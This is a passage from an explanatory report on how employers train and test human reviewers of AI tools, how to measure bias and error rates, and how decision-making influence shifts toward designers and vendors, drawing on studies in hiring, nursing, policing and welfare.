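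There is little direct evidence that such training works. Neither trial by Qazi and colleagues compared trained with untrained doctors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with a chatbot. This combination is closer to the right form than a lecture alone. An employer could test its training by giving it to half of its staff first and comparing how many errors each half catches in the same set of notes. It would have to repeat the comparison when the vendor updates the tool, because the new version may make different mistakes.

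### Who gets trained, and what EU law asks for

For *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (2026), Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,179 US social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. Nearly two-thirds (63.5%) had used AI in their current role. More than half (53.4%) said training on AI tools and how to use them effectively would help them, and 26.6% named a lack of training or understanding as a challenge. Only 9.8% said this lack had kept them from using AI, which suggests a fair number use it without feeling prepared.

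The answers also show what training should cover. About 29% used AI for clinical documentation and 32.5% for letters and reports, but only 4.2% for predicting risk. For most respondents, a session on checking drafts would be more useful than one on interpreting scores. Many respondents (42.1%) had no role in decisions about AI at their workplace. The National Association of Social Workers and two federal departments distributed the survey. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession.

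From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, as data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. These organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They must take into account people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which they use the tool, and the people on whom they use it. Under the new text, organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

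Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. A strict duty would also have been hard to enforce, since nobody had settled what level was sufficient. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises employers to document their training and awareness programmes but says they need not certify individual staff. Employers that use high-risk systems have further duties concerning the competence of the people who oversee those systems. Under Article 4 alone, an employer that takes the required factors into account could probably comply by running a course and keeping a record of it, without testing whether staff catch more errors afterwards.

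## Testing the tool and its reviewers across many cases

An employer has to count results over many cases to find out how many wrong outputs get past its staff. Counting can also reveal faults in the tool that even an excellent reviewer would miss, because the faults aren't visible in any single case.

### A fault that no single case contains

Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. A recruiter checks its output for ten men and ten women. On average, five men and four women make the list, which wouldn't look odd. In about two out of five such groups, at least as many women as men will make it, even though the tool favours men. She could read every rejected woman's application carefully and still not notice the bias, because the tool also rejects half of the equally qualified men.

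It takes far more applicants to tell such a gap from luck. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap, and should detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 50% and 40%, n is about 385, so the employer needs nearly 400 men and 400 women. A gap of 20 points (50% against 30%) would take only about 90 in each group, and a gap of 5 points (50% against 45%) more than 1,500. A recruiter who sees 20 applicants a week would need about nine months to detect the 10-point gap. Ten recruiters who pooled their records would need about a month.

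In real data, it is hard to tell which applicants are equally qualified. A gap of 10 points might partly reflect differences in experience or a missing licence. An analyst can adjust for such differences, but the recruiters know which qualifications the job really requires, and so which differences could justify a gap.

An employer can also run the same application through the tool twice, changing only the name. If the score changes, the name is probably the reason, and a few dozen pairs may be enough to show a pattern. Some tools score an identical application differently on a second run, so the test also needs some unchanged pairs for comparison. The test only checks the effect of names, so a tool that lowers scores for career breaks could pass it and still shortlist fewer women.

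### Reviewers who knew the tool discriminated

Many employers rely on human reviewers to stop a tool from discriminating. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether reviewers do this. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to.

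The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a measure of job performance, and had decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained two kinds of tool on the results. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

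Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third had the generic one. The screen graded every characteristic, much as feature weights do, so a user of the generic tool might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told the generic tool's users explicitly that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

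The professionals followed both tools equally readily. Those without a tool tended to favour women, those with the fair tool favoured neither sex, and those with the generic tool tended to favour men. The generic tool also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when a tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, these people chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either tool. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But even a weak influence is enough to put a group at a disadvantage when it favors the same side over thousands of decisions.

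Some participants may have known the generic tool was biased and followed it anyway. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so anyone who thought gender predicted performance had a reason to use it. The experiment can't distinguish these participants from those who overlooked the warning. In both cases, the warning and visible weights did not keep the tool's bias out of the decisions.

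### People who mirrored the tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger effect. They asked 528 people online to pick three of five candidates for jobs such as housekeeper or nurse practitioner, with four minutes for each set. Two candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with CVs of about the same quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose and catch people who weren't paying attention. Anyone who left him out had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

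Participants favoured each group about equally often when they saw no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the researchers showed them recommendations from a simulated AI with a moderate racial bias, based on tests of real language models, participants copied the bias almost exactly. For high-paid jobs, for example, when the AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time, people favoured them 75% of the time. When the AI recommended candidates from one group only, people favoured that group about 90% of the time for high-paid jobs and 85% for low-paid ones. Hiring experience made no measurable difference, and the recommendations swayed even some people who thought they were poor.

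According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. The experiment suggests that human review may do little about bias, but it is limited as evidence about recruiters because most participants had little or no experience of hiring. The four qualified candidates were also so evenly matched that following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker one, and many people may have used it to break a tie. That could explain why they followed it so much more closely than the professionals in Italy and Germany did.

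Breaking ties this way is hard to fault in any one case, because all four candidates deserved a place on the shortlist. Only a count across 1,526 shortlists showed how much the AI's racial preference had determined who got a place.

### Working out a track record

A tool's track record is how often it has been right in this workplace and for people like the one concerned. Anyone can calculate it with simple division. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a certain condition, and the tool flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the other 950. Then 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are right.

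The vendor could truthfully advertise the same tool as catching 80% of cases, or as 89.5% accurate, but a nurse can't tell from either figure how seriously to take an alarm. Even a tool that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. A nurse who knows that about 30% of flagged patients have the condition won't conclude that the tool is broken when most of its alarms are false. She can also work out that a patient the tool doesn't flag has just over a 1% chance of having the condition, since 10 of the 865 unflagged patients have it.

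The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the condition is. The table assumes that the tool always catches 80% of people who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

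A figure from a specialist clinic could therefore badly mislead a nurse on a general ward, so the first thing to ask for is local results. Missed cases are hard to find, because the hospital will learn about the 10 patients the tool overlooked only if it follows up people who never set off an alarm, or at least a random sample of them.

The next step is to compare results by group. Suppose 40 of the 50 patients speak the hospital's main language well and 10 don't, and the tool catches 36 of the 40 but only 4 of the 10. It still catches 80% overall, but 90% of the fluent speakers and 40% of the others. Ten patients are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is a good reason to collect more data.

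She should also ask when someone last tested the tool and what has changed since, such as the version, the form staff fill in or the mix of patients. A tool's answers can change even when its accuracy doesn't. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older language model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke used eight reasonable setups that differed in details such as the instructions. Accuracy, measured as agreement with human coders, stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different setups. If a tool for sorting benefit claims behaved like this, an update could change the result for many claimants without changing the tool's accuracy. Even when Yorke ran the same setup five times, about 5% of the questions changed label at least once.

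A tool's measured accuracy also depends on which cases the test left out, so that is worth asking about. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A vendor that drops "unclear" cases from its test could make its tool look more accurate in the same way.

Yorke proposes a short record for each tool that covers its intended use, the version tested, the cases excluded, the results, the rule for human review and the person responsible. A nurse or caseworker could read most of it without help, though nobody has tested whether such records improve decisions. Official requirements cover only part of this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but lets providers choose suitable measures and thresholds. The British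 government's template for publishing details of public-sector tools lets public bodies leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

### What an override rate leaves out

Reviewers also have a track record, and the easiest part of it to collect is the override rate, because the software can log it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. A rate above zero is much harder to interpret.

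Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and reviewers override 50 of the 1,000. They may have caught 40 of the errors or only 5.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Tool errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right outputs overturned | 10 | 45 |
| Tool errors left in place | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 20 | 90 |

Team A has cut the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 20, while Team B has raised it from 50 to 90. Yet both teams have an override rate of 5%, the same as the tool's error rate, so a manager could easily assume that either team is catching the tool's errors.

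*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a legal article, argues that organisations should continuously assess how well human control works, because oversight can otherwise leave people worse off. Team B is an example of this. To tell the two teams apart, the employer needs some cases where it already knows the output is wrong.

### Planting errors

The most reliable way to get such cases is to create them. In the EDPS's example of X-ray screening, software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. This measures her attention and helps maintain it when real threats are rare.

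A social work manager could do something similar with AI-written notes. She takes 40 notes that colleagues have already verified, puts one error into each, and mixes them with sound ones. If the team catches 22 of the 40, its catch rate is 55%. With so few errors, luck plays a large part. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the catch rate and n the number of planted errors. This gives a range of roughly 40% to 70%. If the team takes a course and then catches 26 of 40, the course may have helped, but the improvement could easily be chance. With 160 planted errors, the range around 55% would shrink to about 47% to 63%.

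The catch rate from a few planted errors is hardly usable for judging one person. A social worker who catches two of four might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 15% and 85%. The test can show whether a team's way of checking works, but it is a poor way to rank the team's members.

As in training, the manager should also count the correct notes that the team wrongly changed, and plant the kinds of error the tool makes. If she plants only wrong names and dates, she won't learn whether the team notices missing facts. Planted errors must never reach a real file. Copies of closed cases are the safest material, although staff who recognise a copy will probably read it more suspiciously than usual.

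A reviewer can notice an error without being able to change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but has no practical capacity for independent judgement. It recommends examining how often reviewers escalate cases, whether they report near misses, and whether they were able to change outcomes. A planted-error test could cover part of this by tracking what happens after a reviewer notices each error. If a recruiter objects to a ranking but the rejection email would still have gone out, the test should not count her objection as a catch.

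### Time per case and blind second review

A low catch rate may mean that reviewers have too little time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of this with an AI reviewer, which checked AI-written briefs containing one wrong figure each. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups, and all of them with nine. Each result rests on only 25 faulty briefs, and people, unlike software, get tired and bored. But an employer could run much the same test on its staff by giving similar groups the same planted errors with five, ten or twenty minutes per note.

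Logged review times are easier to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision. The time available should be more than a competent reviewer needs. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and the median is two, most notes weren't properly checked. A long review time proves less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

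Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that somebody thought of, while a second review of ordinary cases can find mistakes that nobody anticipated. The EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, in which the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it, and parallel review, in which both judge the case without knowing what the other decided, so the first opinion can't sway the second. When the tool produces a score or recommendation, it makes sense to hide that from the second person as well. A draft note can't be hidden, because both reviewers have to read the same text.

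Two blind reviews of the same notes can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 20, with 15 on both lists. The first reviewer caught 15 of the 20 errors the second found, or 75%. If her 30 are also 75% of all the errors, there are about 40 in total. Together they found 35, so about five remain. This assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some errors are obvious to everyone and others are hard for almost everyone to spot, so the true number left is probably higher.

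When the two reviewers disagree about a decision rather than a note, someone has to settle who was right. Two experienced caseworkers may reach different views on a referral because it is hard, without either having made a mistake.

The results are of little use if only managers see them. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained that they got no feedback on how their own decisions or the AI's turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

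### Who watches what

A recruiter can't do all this between interviews, and some of it requires access or skills she doesn't have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers watch how the tool performs over many cases, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

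One example is a tool that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score.

| Role | What this person watches | What this person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (case reviewer) | Sound quality, accents and transcription errors in each interview | Ignore the score and judge the applicant herself |
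| Technician (system monitor) | Shifts in scores over time and between groups of applicants | Warn the others and stop the tool |
| Compliance officer | Whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment | Warn the others, stop the tool and propose remedies |

The hiring manager needs no technical expertise for her part, and the framework doesn't expect her to detect a 10-point gap between groups. But she can notice things the technician wouldn't think to look for. If three good applicants with the same regional accent get low scores in one week, that proves nothing, but the technician can check the scores of the last 500 applicants for the same pattern. If he finds it, he should tell the hiring managers at once, so they know which interviews to watch in full.

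When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring example, they noticed that dividing the work between two official overseers could leave neither taking responsibility. Each may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The example also leaves all three people to intervene at their own discretion, with no set figure at which anyone must act. An employer could write down, for instance, that the technician pauses the tool if the transcription error rate for any group passes a set limit, and that a named colleague takes over when he is on holiday. The framework allows one person to hold two of the roles, as may happen in a small organisation.

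The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including psychology, law and computer science. They tried the template on four examples, from hiring to air traffic control, and found that it revealed gaps of this kind. It is still unknown whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

### Which cases reach the reviewers

Most organisations can't have someone carefully check every output, so they use some rule to choose which ones a person sees. The share of all errors that reviewers catch equals the share they see multiplied by the share of those they catch. Excellent reviewers who catch 90% of the errors they see, but see only 20% of all errors, catch 18% overall. Mediocre reviewers who catch 55% of the errors they see, but see 80% of all errors, catch 44%. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 20% under the first employer's rule, so that employer would gain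 much more from improving the rule than from better training.

A common idea is to have people review the outputs the tool is least confident about. Yorke tried this on the eight setups for sorting prime minister's questions, flagging every output with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the model, the questions and the threshold were the same. In the main setup, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs. The rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs, so the rule did pick out many of the doubtful ones. But in the setup that flagged 0.9%, where the model reasoned step by step before answering, the remaining outputs were hardly more accurate than the whole set. A department using that setup would have had almost nothing to review and might have mistaken the lack of flags for a sign of accuracy.

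Yorke cautions that when a model reasons first, the software may have read the confidence score before the model reached its final answer. The trial covered one model and one task, and no human reviewers took part. Still, a manager can run the basic check without understanding confidence scores. She needs to know what share of outputs the rule sends to people and how accurate the rest are.

A rule can also steer reviewers away from the errors they should catch. In Allegheny County, for instance, if the faulty queries turned a score of 19 into a 14, the referral fell below the cutoff of 18 and screeners could close it without a supervisor's approval, so the error removed a check that might have caught it.

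The remedy is to also check a random sample of the outputs that the rule passes over. Suppose an agency checks 200 of them thoroughly and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that a sample of 200 contains no errors. If the rule passes over 10,000 outputs a year, up to about 150 could be wrong. That may be acceptable for sorting letters but not for closing child-protection referrals.

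The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the tool is unsure. An agency that oversamples some cases has to allow for that when it estimates the overall error rate. The EDPS also warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect. A claimant who was wrongly refused may therefore get her money late, even if her file is sampled. If it isn't, she gets nothing unless someone uses the errors found in the sample to search for similar cases.

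## How influence moves to those who understand the tools

Finding a fault in a tool does little good unless someone has the power to fix it. The nurse or caseworker who notices the fault often lacks that power, and she may have less say over her own work than before the tool arrived.

### How a knowledge gap becomes a power gap

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts which patients will fall. Someone has to decide whether it should predict all falls or only those that cause injuries, and choose the threshold, the estimated risk at which the tool alerts a nurse. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed falls but more needless checks. Nurses know a good deal that is relevant to both decisions, because they help the patients who fall and know how many extra checks a night shift can manage. But in this hospital, the vendor and the IT department make both decisions while setting up the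 software, and the nurses see only the alerts.

The hospital then asks an analyst to explain the alerts to the wards. When a nurse says the tool keeps missing confused patients, the analyst replies that the model did well in validation. The nurse can't tell whether that answers her point. After a few such exchanges she stops raising the problem, and managers get used to asking the analyst about falls. Nurses have lost the standing to dispute the prediction, the threshold or the analyst's interpretation, even though nobody decided they should have less say.

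### Interpreters who couldn't see inside the tool

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) follows a similar shift in the Dutch police over 31 months. The force's own data scientists had built a tool that predicted where and when burglaries and other common crimes would happen. They chose which facts it used and how high the risk had to be before a square on the map turned red. Police managers decided where to send patrols but left the software to others, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http."

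The intelligence officers had been low-status office staff who looked things up in police databases. Now they had to turn the map into advice. At first they listed every prediction, which took 168 menu selections a week, and the managers ignored the long lists. The officers then asked the data scientists what each prediction was based on. One said that even the top three factors would help. The data scientists sent them the full list of variables but said the algorithm couldn't easily show why it had predicted a particular crime.

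This answer is a little surprising, because the tool used logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. It calculates the probability p of a crime from

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇,

where each x is a fact about the square, such as the time since the last burglary, and each b is the weight the model gives it. Multiplying each fact by its weight and ranking the results gives a rough top three. Such a ranking wouldn't explain why burglars liked a street, and overlapping facts would blur it. But it could have shown whether a prediction came mostly from past burglaries or from facts about the residents. One officer said he would recommend patrols in the first case and warnings to residents in the second. The officers' ignorance therefore seems to have come partly from the way the police divided the work. The data scientists sat in another building and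 met the officers about twice a year.

The officers did find problems on their own. When a family came home at six to find the house burgled, the report gave a time range, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out that the tool counted only the start of the range, which would explain why it so often predicted morning burglaries. They suggested another method, and the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one. Another officer reported that the tool was predicting car burglaries in places where cars weren't allowed. A data scientist answered that the spot really was a parking area.

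The officers had much more success with the managers. They talked to police about what they needed, cut the list to five time slots and two locations, and added details such as weak locks or possible suspects. Managers gave them a regular place in their meetings. Eventually the officers stopped relying on the tool and made their own recommendations from police records, using a simple Excel-based program. They presented these on a single slide without naming the source. The managers usually followed the advice and never noticed the change.

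So influence went to people who seemed to understand the tool, whether or not they did. The officers may well have given better advice than the map. Burglaries in their area fell by 47% in a year, although Waardenburg and colleagues caution that the fall could have other causes. But the managers couldn't judge the advice, because they didn't know whether it came from a statistical model or from the officers' own reading of the files. The officers also suggested which people the police should watch, and nobody checked how they chose them.

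### Explaining decisions they couldn't change

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compared three groups of experts who could not easily overrule an AI tool but still had to explain its decisions. Each researcher had studied one workplace separately, through observation and interviews, before they compared findings. They observed loan consultants at a German bank for about 31 days, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company for about 170 days, and recruiters at a consumer goods company for about 180 days.

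The loan consultants hid the tool's reasons from customers, for instance by turning the screen away, because they feared looking unnecessary. When the consultants couldn't make sense of the reasons, they made up others. One said it was convenient to blame inflation or new income thresholds, since the customer couldn't know. Another insisted that a puzzled customer must have a bad credit record without being aware of it. Customers rarely argued, but some went to another bank, so the consultants never learned how unconvincing they had been. By 2025, managers struggled to show why customers should visit a branch.

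The seed sorters began in much the same way. They had once judged seeds by sight and touch, but now a machine scanned and sorted them. When supply chain managers asked why it had rejected a batch, the sorters blamed the colour without knowing whether that was the reason. The managers complained that this didn't help them decide where to send the seed. So the sorters studied the machine's images, noticed patterns and ran small projects to see how these related to growth in the field. They also began meeting the managers every week. The managers came to rely on the sorters more, including for evidence when a buyer complained.

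The recruiters had little authority before the tool arrived. Senior managers thought they knew better who would succeed in the business, and dismissed candidates on what one recruiter called "vague arguments". When the tool took over the selection, recruiters could no longer see CVs or motivation letters, but they welcomed its scores as objective facts they could show the managers. One manager then asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters spent four months with the developers designing a report that compared each candidate with current employees and suggested interview questions. Managers used the report, and the recruiters found them easier to persuade.

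| Group | Did the people they advised value their expertise? | How often did they meet? | What happened to their authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Yes | Usually once | Weakened |
| Seed sorters | Yes | Regularly | Grew |
| Recruiters | Not much | Regularly | Grew, at least at first |

Mayer and colleagues conclude that regular contact let the sorters and recruiters find out which explanations weren't working. They doubt that the recruiters' gain will last. The recruiters had written the descriptions in the report and chosen the employees for comparison, but the report presented both as the tool's work. If no one has to explain the report, the company may decide that it doesn't need the recruiters. The fieldwork ended too early to show whether that happened.

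With only three workplaces, it's hard to be sure that contact made the difference. The sorters also had an advantage unrelated to their clients, because they could open the image of a batch and find out how the seed grew, while a loan consultant never learns whether a rejected customer would have repaid. People can also gain authority without being right. The recruiters became more persuasive after losing the documents they would have needed to check the tool's choices.

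### Who can override a nurse's schedule

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute in the United States, examines the tools that nurses encounter during a shift. It opens with Susan, a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences. She arrives for a night shift she had asked not to work, after spending all week looking for someone who could override the scheduling system. Because Susan is a composite, her story can't show how often this happens. The institute also campaigns on the subject, and calls its research "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*.

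The researchers held eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), from the Chinese news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui). All the nurses belonged to the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that such a small sample can't show how common the problems are.

Nurses have complained about Timpani, the scheduling software that the hospital chain HCA uses at more than 130 of its hospitals. They said it had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members do not show how well the software works, and that Timpani has saved nursing managers a lot of time.

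HCA also says nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises a Wired magazine investigation. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, told Wired that she requested 50 particular shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time. Nurses said they now spend more time trading shifts and appealing their schedules.

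HCA and the nurses could both be right. A nursing leader may be allowed to change any shift but have time to reconsider only a few, or the nurses may not know whom to ask. HCA could largely settle the matter by publishing how many requests for changes it receives and grants, and how long they take. But some complaints may be about the budget rather than the software. Wells and Park argue that hospitals are short of staff mainly because they cut costs. If a hospital sets a scheduling tool to plan for too few nurses, a nurse who wins her appeal only passes the bad shift to a colleague.

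The report also covers Oxevision, which monitors patients, and a charting application from Epic, a medical records company. In the composite story, a remote nurse whose name Susan never learns sends her to check on a patient at risk of falling. Susan later corrects AI-written summaries of patients' records. Wells and Park say hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors.

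An earlier survey by the same union asked about overrides more directly. Advisory Board (2024) reports that, among nurses whose workplaces used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes, risks and discharge needs, 40% said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. There can be a good reason to prevent edits, because they would make it hard for the hospital to find out how often the tool was right. The hospital can keep the scores uneditable as long as nurses are free to act against them and to record why.

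### Up to the designers and out to the vendors

Government offices went through a similar shift long before today's AI. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described it in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials once judged each case themselves. Later they worked through it on a screen, and eventually computers decided routine cases without them. Discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT specialists who turned the law into software. This also makes mistakes more consistent, because a designer's misunderstanding of a rule affects everyone's cases rather than just one caseworker's.

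*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes part of this shift in a Dutch city, where caseworkers use a tool called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written rules, so in principle a caseworker could read and dispute them, and she still makes the final decision in each case. But a "product owner" at the city commissions and manages the software as a way of carrying out city policy, and legal experts check the rules. If a caseworker thinks Avola applies the rule on shared housing incorrectly, she can correct her own cases, but she has to persuade people in other offices before the tool changes for anyone else.

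Some influence also moves outside the organisation. An outside contractor built Avola, and another company has since bought the contractor. At the bank that used CleverLoan, a consultant couldn't find out the real reason for a rejection, even from her manager, because only the vendor knew the rules.

Vendors have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since competitors could copy a published model and fraudsters could learn which answers get a loan approved. But these reasons apply mainly to the code and the exact weights. They rarely justify hiding from staff what the tool predicts, how often it has been wrong in their own office, or who can change its threshold. An employer that signs a contract without securing this information may later be unable to answer its staff's questions.

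Building the tool in-house doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Dutch police did so partly to avoid sharing sensitive data and to control which facts the tool used. The intelligence officers still couldn't get the explanations they wanted, even though no vendor was withholding them.

### What public registers leave out

Some governments now publish registers of the AI systems they use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. The register includes details such as a system's purpose, users, data sources and developer, but Das and colleagues found that it systematically obscures how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain outputs. They conclude that it offers "visibility without contestability".

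A caseworker could therefore learn from the register that her department uses a tool, and which company made it, but not whether she may depart from its output. The researchers read only the register, and departments may explain these things to staff elsewhere. 86% of the systems are for internal use, to make government more efficient. Some of those may not need much explanation, though internal tools can still affect employees, for example by scheduling their work.

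The Dutch city's register gives the public more information. Its entry on Avola describes the data, the caseworkers' discretion, the relevant laws and how to complain. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people to map how the tool fits into the city's work. The group included municipal staff, ombudsmen who handle citizens' complaints, and members of civil society groups. They identified hazards that the register did not reveal, such as people being unable to contest a wrongful decision. A register can describe a complaints procedure without showing whether complaints change anything. The staff who took part managed the tool or worked on AI governance, so the study can't show what caseworkers would have added.

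Registers can still be useful inside an organisation. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research in which having to fill one in prompted public bodies to take stock of their algorithms and the risks. But it's unclear whom these registers are for, and Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the city had never specified this. A register written for caseworkers would at least list who can change the rules or the threshold, and how to reach them.

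### When professionals should lose some influence

Professionals can use their discretion badly, and clients can suffer for it. Before the bank automated its loan decisions, a customer's chances depended partly on which consultant she saw. Most of the bail judges who overrode their tool did worse than the tool would have. A ward manager who draws up the schedule by hand can give her friends every Christmas off. In cases like these, a tool that applies the same rules to everyone can protect people from arbitrary treatment.

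Senior managers had been rejecting candidates after an hour's conversation, and recruiters could now use the scores to question a manager's first impression. That helps candidates only if the scores predict performance. One manager partly justified hiring a candidate he had doubts about by pointing out that she had the highest AI score. If the score was wrong, it was a poor reason for the decision, just as a first impression would have been.

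Some professionals gain influence honestly, by learning what a tool can and can't show. The seed sorters did this, and the lung radiologists who questioned an opaque tool came close. An employer that wants staff to learn this way has to let them keep access to the scan, seed or application itself, and give them some time to study it.

Whoever decides should have to answer to people who know the work, but it would be a mistake to return every decision to the professional who used to make it. A customer could at least argue with the loan consultant who once made the decision, but she will never meet the person who set the software's threshold.

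### A say before the contract is signed

Staff have the best chance of shaping a tool before their employer buys it. 404 Media reports that the California Nurses Association has demanded that workers be involved at every step of development and be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed". A veto could hurt patients if staff used it to block a tool that works, but there are good reasons to give staff a role short of a veto. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) observed developers of a hiring tool who alternated between excluding and including hiring experts' knowledge. They concluded that machine learning and such expertise depend on each other.

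Before an agency chooses a tool, a few caseworkers could try it on thirty closed cases, including some unusual ones, and note which important facts it could not take in. Loan consultants testing CleverLoan this way might well have noticed that its form had no room for a good explanation of an overdraft. The caseworkers could also ask for a contract that lets staff see local test results, gives them notice of updates and allows the employer to change the threshold. An employer can insist on such terms while vendors are still competing for the sale, but has much less leverage afterwards.

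### Access to results

Test results let people dispute a tool without understanding how it works. The Dutch intelligence officers argued with the data scientists about methods, where the officers were bound to be at a disadvantage. They could instead have counted how many of the red squares had a burglary in the following weeks, and done the same for an equal number of squares they had picked themselves. A patrol that deters a burglar makes a good prediction look wrong, so a fair test would need some weeks in which patrols ignored both lists. The test would also have shown the managers whether they were right to trust the officers' own advice.

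Staff should also be able to ask for particular comparisons, such as a separate count of confused patients if a nurse suspects the tool misses them.

### Having a threshold reconsidered

An alert threshold, like the one-in-six cutoff for investigating a family, contains a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. If the tool's risk estimates are accurate, a 10% threshold makes sense when a missed fall is nine times as bad as a needless check. For any threshold t, that ratio is (1 − t) ÷ t.

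Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The tool estimates a 40% risk of falling for 50 of them, 20% for 100, 8% for 250 and 1% for the other 600. If these estimates are right, about 66 patients will fall if no one acts to prevent it.

| Threshold | Patients to check | Likely fallers among them | Likely fallers missed | How much worse a missed fall is than a needless check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 20 | 46 | 2.3 times |
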